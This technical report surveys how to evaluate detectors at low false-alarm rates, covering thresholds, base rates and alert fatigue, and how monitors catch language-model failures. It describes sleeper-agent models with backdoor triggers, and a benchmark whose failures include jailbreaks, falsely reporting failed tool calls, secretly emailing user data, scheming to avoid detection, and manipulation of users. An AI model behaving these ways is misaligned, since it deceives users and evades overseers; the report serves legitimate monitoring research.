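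Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first can expose anyone. By the formula for detector A, the first attack has an AUROC of 50.05%, barely above chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches 0.2% of members, twice as many as guessing would, and at 0.001% it catches about a hundred times as many. Such an attack stands out only at very low false-alarm rates, and the researchers suggest reporting results at rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

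They found a real example in the simplest attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 network, the attack had an accuracy of 60% on equal numbers of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the attack identified no members. It was better than guessing only at false-alarm rates above 20%. It was very good at recognising non-members, and all of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members. Accuracy gives equal credit for identifying members and non-members, but a privacy attack only needs to identify members.

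Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, some with the example in question and some without it, and checks which group's outputs the target model's output more closely resembles. At low false-alarm rates, it caught about ten times as many members as earlier attacks. Besides reporting single figures, they recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, so that the range from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much space as 10% to 100%.

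The argument applies only partly to OOD detection. An attacker gains from each member identified and loses little by missing the others, whereas every OOD input that a detector misses may do harm. But in both cases positive results need to be reliable, and this gets harder as members or OOD inputs become rarer.

A researcher with a background in differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person, proposed the same standard for classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in language models. Responding to Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), the researcher suggested reporting detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, along with a log-log ROC curve. Anthropic had trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A linear classifier applied to the models'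 internal activations detected when they were about to do so, with an AUROC above 99%.

Detection rates for the main probe followed in reply to the proposal:

| False-alarm rate | Probe catches | Normal scores with an AUROC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 58% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 83% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 95% |

At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the probe did about as well as its AUROC suggests, or slightly better. At 0.1% it caught less than half of what the formula predicts, which nobody could have known from the AUROC. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2024 models that were deliberately trained to have a defect. In 2025, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggested that the task may have been easy because those models were too simple.

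Not all papers report performance at low false-alarm rates. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside AUROC, because wrongly flagging authentic media is harmful and a detector with a strong AUROC can be unusable at a cautious threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests whether a language model's internal states reveal that it is lying, keeps AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. That choice is defensible because the paper studies how far truthful and deceptive states can be separated at all, but the resulting figures don't show whether the detector is fit to use.

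### Setting a threshold from familiar inputs

A user can set a limit on false alarms for any detection score using only ID data. The user scores clean inputs that were not used in training and picks a cut-off that the desired share of scores exceeds. For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 10,000 clean inputs, the cut-off lies just below the hundredth-highest score.

It works on average, at least. Take 99 clean inputs and set the threshold at the highest of their scores. If a new clean input comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one raises an alarm with a probability of 1%. But that is an average over all the samples of 99 that the user might have drawn. The probability that the true rate is above 3% is the probability that all 99 inputs fall in the lower 97% of the distribution:

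$$0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$$

One user in twenty would therefore end up with more than three times the intended number of false alarms.

Measuring the rate of an existing threshold raises the same problem. If a share $\hat f$ of $n$ independent clean inputs raises an alarm, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\hat f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}}$$

With 2,160 clean inputs and a measured false-alarm rate of 1%, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%, which makes the detection rate uncertain too. A detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95 catches 43% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and 55% at 1.4%. Two papers could therefore report quite different detection rates for the same detector at a measured false-alarm rate of 1%.

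The precision of a measured false-alarm rate depends on the number of false alarms in the sample. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false alarms, which means about 10,000 clean inputs for a rate of 1% and 100,000 for a rate of 0.1%. For very low rates, the best possible result may be a test with no false alarms. If the true rate is $f$, the probability of no false alarms in $n$ clean inputs is $(1-f)^n$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

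These calculations assume that the inputs are independent, but 300,000 consecutive frames from one camera provide much less information than 300,000 separate photographs. They also assume that none of the inputs are OOD. If a user takes the inputs from a log in which one in a thousand is OOD, and aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest 0.1% of scores may belong largely to OOD inputs. The threshold would then be too high to detect many similar inputs.

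Privacy research shows that thresholds set for low false-alarm rates can be unreliable in practice. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests often chose thresholds using the target model's own labelled data, which an attacker would not normally have. When they set thresholds on shadow models instead, the false-alarm rate on the target differed from the one they had aimed for. At extremely low rates, retraining the models also greatly changed which examples were flagged, although the ranking of examples was more stable. They cite earlier work on six attacks in which, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 40% of the examples flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) adds that estimating detection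 reliably at low rates takes many observations, which for these attacks means training many target models.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of scores can reduce the number of clean inputs needed. In *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) use a large pretrained model's features to compute two scores for each class: the logit of a simple linear classifier and the closeness to the class's mean features. They model the two scores as a joint normal distribution for ID inputs and assume a very broad normal distribution for OOD inputs. They then flag inputs for which the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density is too low. The user chooses what share of ID inputs to reject.

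Their method also sets a separate boundary for each class, so that every class has the same nominal false-alarm rate. With a single cut-off on the logit, the rate was much higher for some CIFAR-10 classes than for others. A class can have a rate of 20% even when the overall rate is 5%.

The drawback is that the normal distribution has to fit the scores in the tail, where there are hardly any data to check it against. Some of their classes have 100 examples or fewer. A normal model puts the cut-off for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores instead followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (a bell curve with heavier tails) and the same mean and standard deviation, about 0.5% of clean inputs would exceed that cut-off, which is five times the planned rate.

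### One threshold for every kind of OOD input

Benchmarks often use a different threshold for each OOD set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed detector has only one threshold. They recommend choosing it from ID data or a separate validation set, then using it for every OOD set in the test.

The choice between those two options can matter a lot. When they fixed ODIN's false-alarm rate at 5%, it caught 49% of house numbers. They also tried using CIFAR-100 as a validation set and choosing the threshold where the false-alarm rate equalled the miss rate. ODIN then caught 83% of house numbers, but its false-alarm rate rose to 19.6%. CIFAR-100 is close to the training data, so a threshold that catches most of it also flags more normal inputs.

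They also propose a measure of how sensitive a detector is to this choice, the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. At every threshold $t$ one records the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and AUTC is the average of the areas under those two curves, so lower is better:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{false-alarm rate}(t)\, dt + \int_0^1 \text{miss rate}(t)\, dt\right)$$

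Two of their imaginary detectors have an AUROC of 100%. One scores nearly all ID inputs close to 0 and nearly all OOD inputs close to 1, and has an AUTC of 5.2%. The other has an AUTC of 42.7%. Its ID and OOD scores almost touch, so a small error in the threshold would cause many mistakes.

The formula is simpler than it looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score. Hence

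$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{average ID score} - \text{average OOD score}\big)$$

With scores divided by 100, the ten digits at the start of this report average 0.34 and the ten letters average 0.652, which gives an AUTC of 34.4%. Dividing all the scores by another ten raises the AUTC to 48.4%, although dividing the threshold by ten as well would produce exactly the same alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled, and that it gives false alarms and misses equal weight.

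Because AUTC combines two averages, it also cannot show how a detector performs at a low false-alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a detector that trains a network to preserve distances between inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, at 26.4% compared with ODIN's 33.6%, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it caught only 85.9% of the images, compared with ODIN's 95.7%. AUTC is a reasonable warning that a detector needs careful calibration, but it should accompany a detection rate at a fixed threshold, as its inventors recommend.

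### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Clean inputs are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms, but guaranteeing that a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs requires some knowledge of those inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) draws that knowledge from an unlabelled log of inputs. Its example is a survey of insects in freshwater samples, where a known share of the specimens belongs to species missing from the training data, and a scientist checks every alarm.

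Write $F_0(t)$ for the share of clean inputs that score at or below $t$, $F_m(t)$ for the same share in the log, and $\alpha$ for the share of the log that is OOD. The log is a mixture of the two kinds of input, so one can solve for the share of OOD inputs at or below $t$:

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which this estimated miss rate is no more than, say, 5%. Suppose that 10% of the log is OOD, and that 90% of clean inputs and 81.5% of the log score at or below some threshold. The estimated miss rate there is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1, or 5%. If the log's share were 82.5% instead, the estimate would be 15%. Dividing by $\alpha$, which is 0.1 here, makes any sampling error in that share ten times as large, and the multiplier grows as OOD inputs become rarer.

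Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the miss rate exceeds the target by no more than $\epsilon$ if the clean set and the log each contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

inputs. With $\delta = \epsilon = 0.05$ and 10% of the log OOD, that is about 315,000 inputs in each set. With 1% OOD it is about 35 million. In their experiments, much smaller samples were often enough, though the detection rate did fall short of the target when OOD inputs were few.

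The guarantee holds however poor the detector is, because a poor detector can meet it by flagging more inputs. If the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, catching 95% of OOD inputs gives a false-alarm rate of 5% at an AUROC of 0.99, 25% at 0.95 and 68% at 0.80. On six standard data sets, Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 95% and had false-alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%, with higher rates on images.

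The user also has to know $\alpha$, or at least an upper limit on it. Setting it too high is safe but can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated it by up to one percentage point, detection rose by 1 to 5 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points. The method also assumes that future OOD inputs come from the same distribution as those in the log, which the researchers say makes it unsuitable against an adversary.

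Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, replace the known share with an expert who labels inputs while the system runs. They count ID inputs as positive, so their "false positives" are OOD inputs that the system accepts as ID. They promise to keep the false positive rate below 5%, which means catching at least 95% of OOD inputs. Their figures for the original OpenOOD benchmark, converted in the same way, show that detectors caught between 4% and 40% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

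Their system starts by flagging every input. The expert labels each flagged input as ID or OOD, and the system uses these labels to estimate what fraction of OOD inputs it would miss at each possible threshold. It adds a safety margin to each estimate for sampling error. Among the thresholds where the total is below 5%, it moves to the one with the fewest false alarms. Once some inputs go unflagged, the expert also labels a small random share $p$ of those. If $p$ is one in ten, each OOD input found this way counts as ten, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

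If the kinds of input do not change over time, the system provably stays within the limit with high probability, while the expert's workload gradually falls. However, with 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the published formula for the safety margin requires about 18,000 confirmed OOD inputs before any input can pass unflagged. If one input in five is OOD, as in one of the simulations, the expert would first have to label about 90,000 inputs. If one in a hundred is OOD, that rises to about 1.8 million. Looser margins would shorten this period but somewhat weaken the guarantee.

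When the kind of OOD input changes, the old labels become misleading and the miss rate can exceed the limit. Vishwakarma and colleagues use only a window of recent labels, which shortens the time the miss rate spends above the limit but doesn't prevent it from going over. Their method is better suited to a hospital that keeps seeing patients with the same unfamiliar diseases than to one that needs to detect a disease nobody there has seen.

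### When the alarm has to come in time

For a robot or any other system that acts over time, an alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured speed as well as ranking quality. They trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each run, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, and tested eight detectors on 20 runs per fault. After the fault, 334 steps remained. If a detector stayed silent, they recorded its delay as 334. These are averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors:

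| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 87.4% | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| CUSUM | 49.5% | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM predicts the spacecraft's next state from its current state and action, and scores the prediction error. It was better than any other detector at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, and it had the lowest average false-alarm rate when set to catch 95% of faulty steps. But it was the slowest to raise an alarm. For a fault that altered the craft's motion only when the main engine fired, PEDM had the highest AUROC, 63.6%, but in effect never raised an alarm.

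The AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection favoured the same detector for eight of the nine faults, but the detection delay conflicted with both because of the threshold. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal steps, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. PEDM's scores rose after a fault, but usually stayed below that maximum until late in the run. A lower threshold would have made PEDM faster but caused more false alarms.

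For this reason, the delays are not a fair comparison between methods. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of seven of the eight detectors. Some of the quick alarms may also be random. When the fault was a lag in the sensor readings, the fastest detector, which used time-series features, took 73 steps on average, but its AUROC for that fault was 53.3%, hardly better than chance.

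AUROC can also be misleading when a detector's scores change over time. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge. Its AUROC was 90.1% when they compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but its scores also rose towards the end of runs without a fault. When they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, its AUROC fell to 53.9%.

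These results come from one simulated task and one trained program, so the detectors may rank differently elsewhere, but the problem with the thresholds is more general. If steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of 500-step runs. A fair comparison of speed would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate per run, then measure how long each takes to detect a fault.

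## What an alarm means when the event is rare

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. If OOD inputs are rare enough, a detector that flags only one normal input in a thousand can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are OOD.

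### From two rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ inputs, $\pi N$ are OOD, and the detector correctly flags $\pi N d$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are normal, and it wrongly flags $(1-\pi)N f$. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes $N$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 99 of them. It also gives a positive result for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999 people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The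 base-rate fallacy is to answer 99% because one overlooks how rare the disease is.

The same formula is sometimes easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by $d/f$. A positive result on the medical test multiplies the odds of illness by 99, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to 1 to 101.

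### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied the formula to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network that has a couple of dozen users and produces a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are related to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, checks the alarms.

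The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), groups the records into 100,000 daily "events" of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions, so the base rate is the same. The formula then gives:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches 100% | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
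| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

(The 1999 paper prints the first precision as 0.66%, but also describes it as about two thirds.)

When an event is rare, reducing false alarms can improve precision far more than reducing misses. With perfect detection, cutting false alarms from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises precision from 17% to 67%. At the lower false-alarm rate, increasing detection from 70% to 100% raises precision only from 58% to 67%. The two rates matter equally in the odds formula, where halving $f$ has the same effect as doubling $d$. But a detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can't double its detection rate, while its false-alarm rate could fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

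A detector that caught only 10% of intrusions, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million, would also have a precision of 67%. Precision does not measure how many intrusions a detector misses, and neither does the probability that an event is harmless when there is no alarm. Axelsson finds that this probability is always close to 100% and sees no cause for concern, but in his example it would be 99.998% even for a detector that never raised an alarm.

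Axelsson's target was 70% detection with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and he compared it with the few published tests. Anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the target, including one that looked for patterns of known attacks. But in the test of systems that look for such patterns, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks, the closest equivalent to OOD inputs. False-alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and not the normal traffic. The image benchmarks support his suspicion, since many detectors did much worse when familiar objects changed in appearance.

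Axelsson assumes the base rate and says that future work should measure it. The result also depends on what counts as one input. If the system raised a separate alarm for every record it flagged, with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 20 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, and precision would still be 67%. But the 20 true alarms would concern only two intrusions. If the 10 false alarms were unrelated to each other, the officer would have 12 separate matters to investigate, only two of them real.

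### Alarms in one million inputs

The next table gives the number of alarms from one million inputs for a detector that catches 70% of OOD inputs. Precision is in brackets.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms at a rate of 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 70,000 | 45,000 (61%) | 9,000 (89%) | 900 (99%) | 90 (99.9%) |
| 1 in 100 | 7,000 | 49,500 (12%) | 9,900 (41%) | 990 (88%) | 99 (99%) |
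| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 49,950 (1.4%) | 9,990 (7%) | 999 (41%) | 100 (88%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 49,995 (0.1%) | 9,999 (0.7%) | 1,000 (7%) | 100 (41%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 50,000 (0.01%) | 10,000 (0.07%) | 1,000 (0.7%) | 100 (7%) |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the inputs are normal in every row except the first. When OOD inputs become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall by about the same factor to keep precision the same. For at least half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate times the detection rate. With one OOD input in 10,000 and 70% detection, that limit is 0.007%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets it requires testing about 43,000 independent normal inputs without a single false alarm.

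A stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate. The detector in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.95, catches 75% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 50% at 1% and 22% at 0.1%. If one input in a thousand is OOD, its precision rises from 1.5% to 4.8% to 18% across these thresholds, because false alarms fall faster than detections. At the strictest threshold, though, the detector misses 78% of OOD inputs, and 82% of its alarms are still false.

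False alarms also take time to check. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that one analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, one analyst would need more than 800 hours to check the 10,000 or so false alarms in the 1% column. Erbacher gives the example of an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of network data a day (a volume reported in 2011), or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of all packets, a rate Erbacher considers typical or even optimistic, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. Checking them would take almost 37,000 analysts per shift.

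No organisation would have people check packets one at a time, so the staffing figure is best read as an illustration of scale. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when a system analyses whole sessions, and suggests that software could remove repeated alerts before anyone sees them. He cites a survey of security executives in which 37% received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is about 14 an hour, which is more than the 12 an hour that one analyst could handle.

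### Why precision on a benchmark does not carry over

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of OOD inputs than a deployed system is likely to receive. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all their outlier exposure experiments, and *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used the same ratio. Erbacher mentions an intrusion-detection test in which 40% of the examples were positive. Half of the twenty images used earlier to illustrate thresholds were OOD.

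With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same detector has these precisions:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Precision |
|---|---|
| One in two | 94% |
| Two in five | 91% |
| One in six (one OOD input for every five ID inputs) | 76% |
| One in 100 | 14% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.6% |

The area under the precision-recall curve changes in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it for rare anomalies because it takes the base rate into account, but it uses only the test set's base rate. A detector that assigns scores at random has an area of about 17% when one input in six is OOD and about 0.1% when one in a thousand is. The areas given earlier for outlier exposure therefore apply only when OOD inputs are as common as they were in that test.

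If a paper states the ratio of OOD to ID inputs in its test set, a reader can convert its precision to another base rate with the odds formula. Suppose a detector has a precision of 90% on a test with one OOD input for every five ID inputs. The odds that an input is OOD are 1 to 5 before an alarm and 9 to 1 after it, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 45. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the odds are 1 to 999 before an alarm and 45 to 999 after it, so precision is 4.3%.

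This conversion assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in use, and they may not. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) warns against carrying benchmark rates over to deployment. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, for example, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained Android malware classifiers on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. A classifier based on the existing detector DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when they also came from Google Play. In the first case, the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Accuracy was 99.4% in the first case and 98.0% in the second, so it largely hid the difference in detection.

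Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and the detection rate for rare events, but warn that precision is misleading if the test set contains too many positives. In that case they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the alarms match the true labels. This coefficient also depends on the base rate, so it doesn't remove the problem. For the detector in the table above, it would be 0.76 with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and 0.11 with one OOD input in a thousand.

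Researchers know about the base-rate fallacy and still commit it. Arp and colleagues found it in 3 of 30 papers from leading security conferences, and 77% of the authors who answered their survey agreed that it was common in the field. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting malicious commands, including ones that misuse a computer's legitimate tools. When the researchers checked for false positives, they found far more than they had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate.

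A trial like this is the most direct way to measure a detector's precision. People check the alarms, or a random sample of them, and count how many are correct, without needing to know how common OOD inputs are. The trial cannot measure the detection rate, because nobody checks the inputs that the detector misses.

### How false alarms affect the people who check them

The same researchers concluded that analysts should sift through more false alarms rather than risk missing an attack. That conclusion assumes analysts can still pick out the true alarms when most are false.

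In research on this question, "false alarm rate" often means the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. Erbacher found several conflicting definitions in security papers, including some that count missed attacks. If 90% of a system's alarms are false, its false alarm rate in the sense used so far may still be far below 1%.

Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even 50% of alarms being false. He based this on research in power stations, mills and ships, since nobody had yet tested it in intrusion detection. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, later ran an experiment with 52 volunteers, 41 of them from two university courses. They played junior analysts and decided whether to pass each of 50 simulated alarms on to a senior analyst. Each alarm reported logins from two cities too far apart for the user to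 have travelled between them in time. A guide explained the innocent causes, such as a virtual private network that makes a user appear to be elsewhere.

Half of the alarms were false for one group and, according to Roden's thesis, 96% were false for the other. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, report the same experiment but put the second figure at 86%, as do Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*. The collection contains 73 alarms in every version. In the thesis 48 of them are false, and in the later papers 43 are, so the researchers appear to have reclassified five as true. These are the 2023 results, for 25 and 26 participants:

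| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The two groups in Layman and Roden's experiment made almost the same share of correct decisions, although the paper concludes that having fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. Precision falls when a larger share of alarms are false, even if the analyst judges them equally well, and this explains most of the difference in precision between the groups. Someone who passes on 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% with 25 alarms of each kind, but 39% with seven true alarms and 43 false ones. The mean precisions in the experiment were 80% and 42%.

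The difference in time was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the false alarms. According to the 2023 paper, assignment to groups was random, but in the thesis Roden reports accidentally putting all 20 participants from one class session in the 50% group. Most of the volunteers from outside the courses, who took longer on average, were in the other group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that false alarms slow people down.

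It also found no significant difference in how many true alarms people recognised. In the thesis, the group with a high share of false alarms had missed almost none of its true alarms, and Roden suggested that such a high share might even help. But each person in that group saw only two true alarms, and the advantage disappeared after the reclassification. The task also took less than 20 minutes, so it cannot show what happens after months of false alarms.

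Layman and Roden summarise several other studies, whose results are mixed. Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, though according to Layman and Roden the effect appeared only when 99% of emails were harmless. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people made better decisions about the same mixture of alarms if 52% of the alarms in their earlier training had been true, rather than 12%. Practice with known true alarms might therefore help reviewers who rarely see one in their job.

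Trust also affects how people respond to alarms. In other experiments that Layman and Roden cite, people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed its alarms about that often. When they couldn't check whether an alarm was correct, they tended to follow every alarm or ignore them all. An OOD score alone gives a reviewer very little to check an alarm against. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes how distrust could spread in air traffic control. If frequent false collision warnings sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard the other alarms too.

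There is less evidence from real workplaces. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed alerts from a working security operations centre because earlier research had mostly asked analysts about excessive alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined which detection rules create unnecessary work in such centres. Rules caused significantly more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One centre reduced its analysts' workload without losing coverage by applying the study's design principles.

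People expect rules that match general characteristics of malicious behaviour to catch more kinds of attack, but these rules also created significantly more work. An OOD detector is broader still, since it is meant to flag anything unfamiliar. Grouping repeated alarms would reduce the number of cases to review, but a reviewer would still have to work out whether each unfamiliar input matters.

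## How well detectors catch unforeseen failures of language models

Testing an OOD detector requires inputs known to be absent from the model's training data, and these are hard to find for a language model. With an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, anyone can check that the training set contains no house numbers. But a large language model learns from much of the public web, which blurs the line between in- and out-of-distribution, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. Developers also rarely disclose what is in their training data. Training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of AI developers' openness.

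*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, measures how much its test images overlap with the training data of open models, whose data are public. From this, it argues that similar images are also OOD for closed models. That inference holds only if the closed models learned from similar data.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Instead of using existing safety classifiers, they trained their own monitors and deliberately left certain failures out of the training data. They argue that finding failures new to existing classifiers would be a large project in itself, and that developers would soon train the next models on whatever it found.

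### Seven failures left out of training

A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations to flag unsafe ones. MOOD's training set for guard models has 85,164 conversations. The users' messages come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. A language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model's rating of how harmful each reply was determined its label.

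The test data contain seven kinds of failure that the training set lacks:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed tool call worked, or uses a tool that doesn't exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly makes a tool call nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data | 1,488 |
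| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Reveals a harmful plan, and a wish to avoid detection, in its written reasoning | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user excessively | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards actions that harm them | 1,499 |

In the last three, the user's message is ordinary and only the reply is unusual. In the other four, the prompt is unusual too.

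Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were missing from the training data by having a language model search samples of it. In the guard model's training set, the language model flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of conversations and every other kind of failure in less than 3%. The researchers attribute most matches to mistakes by the language model, but controlling replies may still be more familiar to the guard model than the other failures.

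The guard models are built from language models whose pretraining data probably included web text about jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from its later training. The guard models missed nearly all of the insecure code, which supports their argument.

MOOD sets the threshold so that a monitor flags a fixed share, usually 1%, of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations. This false-alarm rate excludes harmless but unfamiliar conversations, so a user with more varied conversations would see a rate higher than 1%.

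### The scores and how they combine

The guard model gives higher scores to conversations it rates as more likely to be unsafe. An ensemble of five guard models uses the highest of the five scores. If the members disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, at least one should give it a high score.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a conversation of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the usual definition is

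$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

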